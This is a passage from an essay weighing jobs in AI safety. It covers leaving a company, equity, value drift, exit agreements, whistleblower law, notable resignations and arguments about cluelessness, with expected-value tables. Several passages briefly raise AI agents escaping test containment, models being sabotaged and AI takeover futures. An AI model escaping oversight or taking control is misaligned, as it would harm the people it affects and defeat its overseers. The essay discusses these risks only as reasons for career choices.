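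They have some evidence. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. SB 3444 is an example of a bill that puts a company's interests first. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills in other states, called its approach "pretty indefensible". At the federal level, the accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary.

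But the companies want different things, and they don't always want weak laws. Anthropic opposed SB 3444 from the start, and OpenAI had endorsed the audit law by late May. It's hard to tell how much campaigners influenced these positions.

The reply is a good reason for somebody to do this work, and for experienced people not to be deterred by a list of things that could go wrong. It is a much weaker reason for someone who has never worked on a law to run a campaign. If she misjudges what legislators will accept, the companies' lobbyists will keep lobbying, and the legislators may be less willing to meet the next person who wants to discuss AI safety.

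## Staying able to leave

80,000 Hours advises anyone who joins a frontier AI company to be ready to resign if the job turns out to be harmful, which mostly means preparing while the job still seems fine. The engineer would need savings to live on and skills that other employers want. She would also need friends outside the company, because if everyone she talks to earns a living from its success, nobody is likely to tell her to leave. She would need to check regularly whether her work has changed, since a security job can turn into capabilities work.

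80,000 Hours also suggests that she constantly ask herself whether she could switch jobs and whether her decisions would make switching harder. Taking out a mortgage that she can afford only on a frontier company's salary would make it harder.

Staying able to leave limits the harm from a bad choice of job only if the person notices the problem, acts on it, and does less harm by leaving than by staying. It doesn't make her better at choosing a job.

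### What the option to leave is worth

Suppose a woman takes a job with a value of +5 if the company is responsible, which has a probability of 60%, and −10 if it isn't. If she can't leave, the job's expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10, or −1. Now suppose she can leave an irresponsible company halfway through, which would halve the harm from 10 to 5. If she has an 80% chance of noticing the problem and a 90% chance of then leaving, she leaves in 72% of the bad cases. The average harm across all the bad cases falls to 6.4, and the job's expected value rises to 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6.4, or +0.44.

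| Chance of noticing | Chance of leaving once she notices | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | +0.44 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 0 |
| 80% | 30% | −0.52 |
| 45% | 100% | −0.10 |

The job is beneficial on average only if her overall chance of leaving an irresponsible company is above 50%. If she probably wouldn't notice that the company was irresponsible, the job isn't beneficial on average, even if she firmly intends to resign.

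Employees could find it difficult to notice a reason to leave. Several people raised this in the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. One feared that a company might run its most dangerous project with a small trusted group and tell nobody else. Another thought that information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people, even when nobody is hiding anything.

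The calculation also assumes that the harm builds up evenly and stops when she leaves. If she spends her first year making training cheaper, the company will keep her improvements after she resigns. If leaving halfway prevented only a fifth of the harm, the job would be worth −0.42 even with a 90% chance of leaving.

She could also leave a responsible company by mistake. If she had a 20% chance of doing that halfway through, which would lose half the benefit, the value of the job in the first row would fall from 0.44 to 0.14. So resigning at the first sign of trouble doesn't help.

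### Pay and equity

Frontier companies pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn by staying for a set time. 80,000 Hours notes that this usually rewards people for staying longer, at least in the first few years, and that it leads some people to stay longer than they think they should.

Suppose the engineer receives equity worth £960,000 that vests monthly over four years. If she decides in March that she ought to leave, waiting until April earns her another £20,000, and waiting from April until May earns her the same again. Each delay seems minor, but after twelve of them she has done another year of harm.

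Equity can also affect her judgement before she considers leaving. If she owns part of the company, she gains when it grows quickly and loses when a regulator stops a release, so she has a financial incentive to believe the release is safe. Vested equity has the same effect until she sells it.

Carlsmith accepts that some of this risk will remain after he joins Anthropic. He plans to keep his lifestyle and commitments modest enough that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing Anthropic's equity, or AI shares in general, lose value. This is demanding because it means ignoring wealth he might actually receive.

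Things other than money can also keep people in a job. Expert 1 in the anonymous survey by 80,000 Hours describes people who stay in a comfortable capabilities job, keep getting promoted, and never quite start on the safety work they came for. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports.

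Most people who accept a job like this would probably say they'd leave if it turned out to be harmful. The engineer will get a better estimate of whether she would leave by looking at her past. If she has never given up money or a good position over a disagreement, the chance may be closer to 30% than 90%.

### Value drift

Pay can keep her in a job that she knows is harmful. She may also stop thinking the job is harmful because of value drift, a change in her views that comes from her surroundings and incentives rather than from arguments she would have accepted beforehand.

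Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey imagines someone who joins OpenAI or Google DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. Eventually she agrees that people exaggerate the danger, though none of the arguments she heard for this would have convinced her when she joined. Expert 1 says that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to believe, or come to believe, that AI will be fairly easy to align, and guesses that motivated reasoning and conformity explain much of this.

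These are impressions, and nobody seems to have measured drift among AI company staff directly. "Have or develop" covers two explanations, because the job may make people more optimistic or optimists may be more likely to apply. 80,000 Hours itself warns that a company's staff are unrepresentative because they tend to be people who believe in its decisions. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to survey recruits before they started and every year afterwards, including those who left.

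People can drift without becoming less afraid. An employee could keep the same estimate of the danger and change her mind about what it justifies. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That seems to be evidence against drift, but it doesn't rule it out. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks his colleagues there understood the risks well but had concluded that nobody would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves. His resignation thread appears in translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

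She might also be right to change her mind. Karnofsky defends racing to the frontier with arguments she could examine before taking any job. But it would be hard for her to tell whether an argument had persuaded her or she had started to want it to be true.

Carlsmith published many of his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so anyone can compare them with what he writes later. He declines to promise that he won't move towards his colleagues' opinions, since they might be correct. That's reasonable, but it leaves his later self to judge whether he has drifted. Expert 1 has a better suggestion, which is to spend some years at AI companies and some elsewhere, so that no single workplace determines a person's views.

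### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose equity that had already vested if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed, according to 80,000 Hours.

In 2024, Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to make a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press covered his case, OpenAI backed down and dropped the practice.

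The agreements also misled people thinking of joining. An applicant who called five former employees and heard no complaints couldn't tell whether they had been happy there or had signed one. The problem may not have been limited to OpenAI, because Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the public controversies about Anthropic.

### What the law protects

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and most of what the signatories feared wasn't illegal.

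Legislators narrowed the whistleblower protections in California's 2025 law on frontier AI late in the process (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The final version covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in California who protects model weights would probably qualify. She might lose the protection around the time she began to need it if the company moved her to speeding up training.

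A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report a breach of federal law, a company's failure to deal properly with a specific danger, or a weakness that could let someone steal AI technology. Its supporters are particularly worried about restrictive severance and secrecy agreements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

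Grassley tried to speed the AI whistleblower bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members arrive in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers but would override some state laws on AI risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

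Even a good law would leave gaps. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. A law against retaliation also wouldn't normally compensate someone for the unvested equity she gives up by resigning.

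### What resignations have achieved

In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, left the company. They said they had lacked support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never provided it. After they left, OpenAI dissolved the team.

The public therefore learned that OpenAI had apparently broken a promise, but OpenAI ended up doing less safety research. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, went to Anthropic, which Fortune (2024) called the main beneficiary of such moves. He could continue his work there, but a researcher who joins a more careful company may be leaving one that needed her more.

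Kokotajlo's departure had the clearest result, but he objected to one document, which OpenAI could withdraw without giving up much and would have found embarrassing to defend in public. Getting a company to slow down is much harder.

Coxon's resignation reached far more people. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation for caution had helped attract him, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. On 8 September 2026 he announced in a post that he was leaving because both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and escape control. Forlini (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

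He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation (*Scoop*, 2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, but a warning that both companies are reckless is unlikely to make it more valuable.

Marks and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and kept their jobs. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. So a resignation can make it easier for remaining employees to speak publicly.

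The effect on policy is harder to find. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes pressure on Congress after Coxon's resignation, but the House had one week of work left before its election break. Legislators had already introduced the main bills in July, after the Hugging Face attack. Amodei called for slower progress four days after Coxon left, but he had signed a statement with a similar message in July, so Coxon deserves little credit for that.

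Forlini complains that Coxon never explained what people should do about the danger. That's slightly unfair, because Coxon favoured agreements between American companies on the pace of progress in his thread, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. He accepted that his own departure wouldn't slow the race.

He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. If he was right, he left before most of the harm. In the calculation above, leaving a quarter of the way through instead of halfway would raise the job's value from 0.44 to 1.16. But someone who leaves because of a prediction is also more likely to be leaving a responsible company by mistake.

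### Ten people who stay

When cautious people leave an AI company, fewer remain to reduce the risk from inside. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines a rushed AI company where only ten employees take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. They have little influence and perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. They can still add safeguards that need few resources and don't get in anyone's way, collect evidence of danger, and use research from outsiders who want to help. Shlegeris thinks they could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful.

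He therefore usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would do similar work. One resignation would remove a tenth of a team of ten, but only half a percent of a team of 200.

Some of Shlegeris's readers think the ten would achieve much less. One said almost every useful safeguard affects someone else's work, and guessed that the team would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. Another thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised the superalignment team, because the promised 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had at the time, spread over four years. A third suggested that people who had already quit must have known how little they could do. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need political skills that are rare among safety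 researchers.

In the same discussion, Shlegeris said he has talked to many people who left because they thought their company wasn't careful enough. Most had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most hadn't directly criticised their employer afterwards. Another reader counted about six who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. If a safety researcher leaves quietly, the company loses someone cautious and the public learns nothing, so her new job has to be considerably better to make up for it.

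More broadly, Karnofsky tells Wiblin he expects that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the overall result would be bad. Competitors who don't believe in the risks would take the investment and much of the talent. Karnofsky has a stake in Anthropic, so this argument favors his own interests. It also concerns everyone leaving at once, rather than one employee's decision to leave.

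Shlegeris' argument is strong for people doing safety work but weak for people like Coxon. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost a capabilities researcher, not one of the few people making it safer. The example with two kinds of company treats work at an irresponsible one as harmful, which is probably right for most jobs there. But a security engineer may be most useful at such a company. She should ask whether her work still reduces the danger, and leave if, for example, managers ignore her reports while telling customers how good their security team is.

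### Pressure from within

Staff can also try to change a company without leaving it. In July 2026, leading AI figures, including Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they wrote that industry, government and society might need the option to gain time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for one company to do this alone.

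One of the signatories runs the company, so it's odd to call this pressure from staff. The statement asks only for an option, and nobody promised to use it. But an employee who wants a slower release can now point to a statement her own boss signed.

OpenAI's staff applied much stronger pressure in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, accusing him of dishonesty, employees threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. The employees had one specific demand and somewhere to go, since Altman seemed ready to take them to Microsoft. But the board they defeated was supposed to put the company's mission before its profits, so powerful employees won't necessarily make a company more careful.

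Savings and friends outside work are therefore useful even to someone who never resigns, because a manager has less reason to listen to an employee who can't easily leave. What she asks for also matters. Karnofsky told Wiblin that animal welfare campaigners won many promises from food companies to use only cage-free eggs, because the change helped the hens and cost the companies little. By the same logic, AI staff might start by asking their employer to publish its exit agreements.

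80,000 Hours warns that complaining, whistleblowing or resigning will often make no difference and might backfire. Someone who argues badly for caution can make caution look foolish. 80,000 Hours also advises against taking a job mainly to change the company's culture.

### What to settle before signing

The engineer has the most bargaining power, and probably the clearest judgement, before she accepts.

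1. Contract terms. She should ask for the exit agreement along with the employment contract, and have a lawyer read both. She needs to know when her equity vests, whether the company can cancel it afterwards, and whether anything would stop her from criticising the company, revealing the terms or joining a competitor. She can also agree beforehand what she may publish, as Carlsmith did.
2. A savings target. If she spends £4,000 a month and might need nine months to find another job, she needs £36,000 that she can withdraw quickly. She should count the company's equity as worth nothing. She could also limit her spending to what the UK institute would have paid her, so that she could afford to move there later.
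3. Written conditions for leaving. "If the company becomes irresponsible" is too vague, because she will be able to tell herself that it hasn't. She could write that she will leave if she spends more than a third of her time for six months on making training faster, or if the company drops a published safety commitment without replacing it. Carlsmith has set himself one fairly clear condition, which is that he would treat being unable to do the public writing he wants as a strong reason to go.
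4. An outside person to check them. This should be somebody who earns nothing from the company and isn't afraid to annoy her. They could meet every six months, on dates fixed in advance, and go through the list.

The fourth precaution is hard to carry out because she can't share the company's secrets. OpenAI, for example, dismissed three employees over its rules on sensitive information. She should therefore choose conditions that her friend can check from public documents or from a rough account of how she spends her time. If a condition is met, she could resign or explain in writing why she is staying. Her friend can then compare the explanation with what she wrote before she joined, and tell her whether it would have convinced her then.

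## Whether anyone can know that a role does more good than harm

The advisers' rules all assume that someone can tell, at least roughly, which jobs do more good than harm. Karnofsky doubts this even about his own work. In an 80,000 Hours interview published on 30 October 2025, he called AI a terrible cause for anyone who needs to feel sure of doing no harm. He thought the odds of doing good were worse than 51 to 49.

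### Karnofsky's odds

Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether 51% was more realistic. Karnofsky said people had somewhat more clarity than they used to, but not a lot.

Wiblin then suggested that the answer depends on how far ahead one looks. Over a billion years, he accepted odds of something like 51 to 49 that the work helps. But he thought people looking back in 20 or 50 years at today's work on alignment or security would find odds closer to 60 to 40 that it had helped. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that 60 to 40 becomes more reasonable as the scope gets smaller. But most people go into AI hoping to improve the whole future, and he expects the odds of doing that to look worse as people think of more considerations. He put them at "50+ε%", meaning that good is very slightly more likely than harm.

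Most projects probably won't matter at all, so this doesn't mean that any given project has a 49% chance of making things worse. If a project has a 95% chance of making no difference, and the remaining 5% splits 51 to 49 between helping and doing harm, it has a 2.55% chance of helping and a 2.45% chance of doing harm.

Karnofsky gave some mundane examples of how good work could backfire. A promising alignment method might draw researchers away from another method that would have worked. A safety researcher might do excellent work but annoy the one person whose help turns out to matter. Giving a government a new power could be risky even if officials can decide later whether to use it, because nobody knows who will be in office by then.

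He thinks AI is worse than global health in this respect, because almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI some group is usually trying to do the opposite of what you are. But he considers the scope of the effects we count a bigger problem. Even handing out malaria nets, he says, would have close to a 50–50 chance of doing more good than harm if we judged it by its effects on all future generations.

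Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed, because mistakes partly cancel out when there are many projects. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing good, and all the projects are equally important and independent. With 100 projects, the good ones have about a 54% chance of outnumbering the harmful ones. With 10,000, the chance is about 98%. But if most of the projects rest on the same mistaken belief, doubling their number doubles the harm.

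### Why security and forecasting aren't exempt

Karnofsky's doubts apply even to information security, because protecting a model from thieves also protects it for an owner who might become a tyrant. Forecasting could also make tyranny more likely, though less directly. If a forecaster convinces a government that dangerous AI is close, the government might take over the leading company, and then one president would control the most powerful AI in the world.

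The problem also applies to roles outside policy. Karnofsky thinks most AI work affects policy a little, and that almost any policy change either concentrates power or spreads it. Even technical alignment research affects policy, because politicians will react to how solvable alignment looks.

If future AI systems can suffer, an engineer who builds better barriers around one might be helping to imprison it. Karnofsky also suggests that some AIs might turn out to be better than humans, in which case alignment would keep an intellectually unsophisticated species in charge of the universe forever. He argues that nobody should feel confident about this, though he doesn't claim it is likely.

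The total effect of preventing human extinction also depends on whether the future would be good. If people survive and spread through space, they might take factory farming with them or create digital minds that suffer. Extinction would still be terrible for everyone alive at the time.

An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily leave the universe empty, so the value of preventing one is the difference in value between a future under human control and a future under AI control, and nobody can describe either. Suppose the future under human control is worth +50. Preventing the takeover then gains 70 points if the future under AI control would be worth −20, but loses 30 if it would be worth +80.

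New considerations can also change how much good a job seems to do without making it seem harmful. Karnofsky used to emphasise preventing the theft of model weights. In the same interview, he imagined ten companies with similarly capable AI models, three of which were impossible to steal from. A foreign government would steal from one of the other seven, so the protection wouldn't achieve much until all ten companies had it. But if attackers had sabotaged seven of the ten models, the three that still worked would be very valuable. He has therefore been thinking about putting more emphasis on preventing sabotage. An engineer who chose weight protection a few years ago because it seemed the safest option might now choose differently.

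### Clifton's departure

Jesse Clifton went further than Karnofsky. He was executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. Clifton (2025), in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, wrote that he was stepping down because he had become "increasingly convinced by arguments that we are clueless about the sign" of such work, meaning whether it does more good than harm. For the previous six years, he had considered this work the most important thing in the world.

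Cluelessness is the position that we can't say, even roughly, whether an action's total consequences are good or bad. Clifton thought it might apply to his own field and to any attempt to improve total welfare.

He kept trying to do good, including through work on AI. He stayed at the centre part-time to help with the handover and took a second part-time job at Polaris Ventures, where he would lead grantmaking on animal welfare and help with grants related to AI. He thought his values were more likely to favour animal welfare work than his old job, but he wasn't confident that animal welfare work avoided the same objection.

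The centre's other conceptual researchers had come to a view similar to his, but the board and the rest of the staff hadn't. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, said they took the arguments seriously but still believed in the centre's mission. Taylor also left a few months later, but for a different reason. She expected to do more good by working on other priorities for the long-term future (Taylor, 2025, *Summer Update 2025*), so she evidently still thought she could compare how much good different work would do.

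### A probability near one half, and no probability at all

Karnofsky thinks his work does slightly more good than harm, while Clifton thinks nobody can say whether it does more good or more harm.

Suppose a testing job is worth +10 if outside testing is good for the world and −10 if it is bad. If the chance that it's good is p, the job's expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. When p is 51%, the expected value is +0.2, which is small but positive.

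Suppose the engineer has read everything she can find, and her evidence still doesn't favour any particular number between 0.3 and 0.7. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability and call every number in the range admissible. The last column of the table adds a small bonus to the job, such as one day a week of other work that is certainly worth +1.

| Chance that testing is good | Expected value of the job | Expected value with the bonus |
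|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −4 | −3 |
| 0.4 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.6 | +2 | +3 |
| 0.7 | +4 | +5 |

The job is good at some admissible values of the chance and bad at others, and she has no more reason to choose the midpoint, 0.5, than 0.4 or 0.6. If the chance were exactly 0.5, she would be indifferent between taking the job and declining it, so even a small bonus would be enough reason to take it. But across the whole range, the job with the bonus could be worth anything from −3 to +5, so the bonus doesn't settle whether she should take it.

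The earlier calculation with two jobs assumed that there was a correct number and that her estimate could be ten points away from it. If Clifton is right, there may be no correct number.

A vague probability doesn't always prevent a decision, though. If the good outcome were worth +30 instead of +10, the job's expected value would be 40p − 10, which ranges from +2 to +18. The engineer should then take the job even though she can't say how likely it is to do good.

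### What nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a colleague of Clifton's on the centre's conceptual team, has developed the most detailed case for cluelessness. It rests on what he calls unawareness, meaning that people can describe some possible futures only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all. For example, "AI takeover" covers futures so different that no single score makes sense for all of them.

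In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes comparing actions despite this by evaluating each one under every reasonable way of filling in the missing details, and preferring one action to another only if it does better under all of them. When he applies this method to an imaginary AI safety project, the project comes out good under some reasonable estimates and bad under others.

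DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, which means counting everyone it affects, however distant, we need some reason to expect better total consequences from it. A rule of thumb isn't enough.
2. If we understand the consequences too vaguely, we can't say which action has the better ones.
3. We do understand them that vaguely.

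It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. This applies to all three of the engineer's offers and to staying at home. So she can't use the argument to reject the company's offer and then accept METR's on the grounds that METR does more good overall. She also can't use it to excuse capabilities work, because DiGiovanni accepts that other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still apply.

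Some critics answer that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which are larger doesn't make them exactly equal, and that any new discovery would make them unequal.

Others think people can judge what does good overall at least slightly better than chance, which would be enough to support odds like Karnofsky's. DiGiovanni doubts that they can. Some people are good at forecasting the next few years, but he considers this only weak evidence that anyone can judge the total consequences of an action. People may also be more likely to think of possibilities that happen to interest them. And effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad.

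A third objection is that everyday decisions are vague in the same way, and nobody thinks we are clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday life we usually understand how things work, or have often succeeded in similar cases.

DiGiovanni's third premise is convincing for the next billion years, but much less so for the next twenty, when people can see some results and correct some mistakes. An impartial person does have to count the rest of the billion years too, as DiGiovanni would say, but most people who want to work on AI risk also care about the people alive today, and a catastrophe in ten years would be bad for them whatever happened later.

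### Setting aside what we can't judge

Clifton and DiGiovanni have also helped to develop a possible solution. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) suggest setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. On their view, not knowing how an action affects some people shouldn't cancel our reasons to help others. They don't claim that the effects we set aside are small.

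Suppose the engineer is choosing between two evaluators that do similar work, one of which is careless about containing its tests. She has no idea which would be better for people in the year 3000. But the careless one is clearly worse for people whose websites an escaped AI agent might attack next month. If she sets the distant future aside, she should choose the careful one.

Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of bracketing. In the bottom-up version, someone choosing between options sets aside each affected person for whom she can't tell which option is better, then adds up the effects on everybody else. In the top-down version, she looks for the largest groups of people for which she can tell which option is better in total, and prefers an option if it's better for all of those groups.

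The bottom-up version can fail to recommend an action that is certain to do more good than harm. Suppose a security fix will save three lives in one of two towns and cost one life in the other, and the chance that the first town is the one that benefits could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. For either town, the expected effect ranges from 0.6 lives lost to 2.6 lives saved. If we treat each town as one person, the bottom-up version sets both towns aside and gives no reason to install the fix, even though the fix is certain to save two lives on balance. The top-down version considers the towns together and recommends the fix. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version anyway, as a response that centres on individual people.

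The top-down version gives no answer when a choice helps one large group, hurts another, and it is unclear which effect is bigger. For example, strict security rules might clearly help people who would otherwise be victims of a future theft and clearly hurt people who would live under a more powerful government.

This may happen very often. Almost any choice changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born later, so for each option, some happy future people will exist only if she chooses it. Someone could avoid this by counting effects by place and time instead of by person, but it's hard to see why a place should matter morally.

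Both versions can also rank three jobs in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues argue that this needn't lead anyone into a series of swaps that leaves them worse off, but the engineer would still need another rule for choosing among the three.

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits over attempts to improve the distant future. That could be a reason to leave AI risk for global health or animal welfare, as Clifton partly did. But AI could kill people who are alive today, so setting the distant future aside doesn't automatically rule out AI work. The engineer would need evidence that her particular job makes a near-term disaster less likely, and that it helps more than the best work on animal welfare would.

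### Reasons to take a job anyway

Karnofsky replies that 51-to-49 odds of doing good are worth having on what may be the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity. At those odds, a job that could make the future 1,000 points better or worse would have an expected value of +20. A smaller project with 60-to-40 odds and only 10 points at stake would have an expected value of +2.

This argument works only if the good and bad outcomes are about the same size. If the bad outcome were 5% bigger, at −1,050, the first job would be worth 510 − 514.5, or −4.5, and nobody can estimate the size of future outcomes precisely enough to rule that out. The argument also doesn't help anyone choose between jobs in AI, since people can claim that any of them gives a slight edge on the same vast problem. And it doesn't refute Clifton, who doesn't think anyone can know that the edge exists.

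If the engineer declines all three offers, whatever happens instead will also affect the future in ways she can't predict, so cluelessness gives her no reason to treat declining as the safe choice. DiGiovanni agrees that everyone has to choose something, but says that this doesn't show which option is better. The engineer may therefore take a job, but this argument doesn't help her decide which one.

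*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a 2026 essay, considers the answer that we may as well assume the argument is wrong, because if it's right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another. But it accepts part of DiGiovanni's reply. If we also have reasons that don't depend on total consequences, assuming the argument is wrong could lead us to neglect them.

### Reasons to prefer one job to another

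DiGiovanni points out that it matters where someone thinks his argument goes wrong. The table applies his suggestions to choosing a job.

| What she concludes | What she should look for |
|---|---|
| She can set aside the effects she is clueless about | A job that clearly helps people or animals soon |
| She should still make a best guess about all the effects | A job that looks good even after she has considered tyranny, the interests of AIs and the value of the future |
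| She should wait until people understand more | A job that lets her save money and learn |

The last option is less neutral than it looks, because her views may drift while she waits.

She can also compare jobs that depend on the same unknown. Suppose a second evaluator does the same work as the testing job worth 20p − 10, but contains its tests so badly that the expected damage lowers the job's value by two points, to 20p − 12. She can't say whether either job is good, but the first is two points better at every admissible value of p. This method works well for two testing jobs but badly for comparing a testing job with a political campaign, because those depend on different unknowns. DiGiovanni could object that the careful evaluator might last longer or become more influential, so the two testing jobs don't have quite the same distant effects.

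She has a reason to give extra weight to local effects that she can check, because she can change what she does if the results are bad. Within a year she could learn whether an AI agent escaped from a test she was watching, or whether a company fixed a flaw she reported. This favours building secure test environments over running a campaign whose success nobody could recognise. However, people who want visible results may avoid the biggest dangers, where results are hardest to see.

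*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another 2026 essay, argues that DiGiovanni makes a difficult task harder by judging actions by total welfare. It recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions. If a company would expect the engineer to describe its models as safer than she believes they are, that is a reason to decline its offer, whatever the long-term consequences. Dishonesty would count against a campaign for AI safety in the same way.

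Personal fit can decide between jobs that otherwise look about equally good. Karnofsky would give a lot of weight to where someone will be happy, even when they are choosing between AI and a different cause. He adds that doing anything well can bring unexpected benefits. People told him it would be completely nuts to work on GiveWell if he understood the AI situation, but he now thinks its success helped AI safety. This is one case, and he is judging his own career, but it's a good reason not to dismiss a job that suits someone because its effects on AI look small.

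Fit doesn't show whether a job is good, though. If the engineer is twice as productive in a job that suits her, the testing job's range of −4 to +4 becomes −8 to +8. She should therefore first rule out any job with a serious harm she can foresee. If METR and the UK institute both pass, and she can't find any other reason to prefer one, she can choose the one where she would enjoy the work more.
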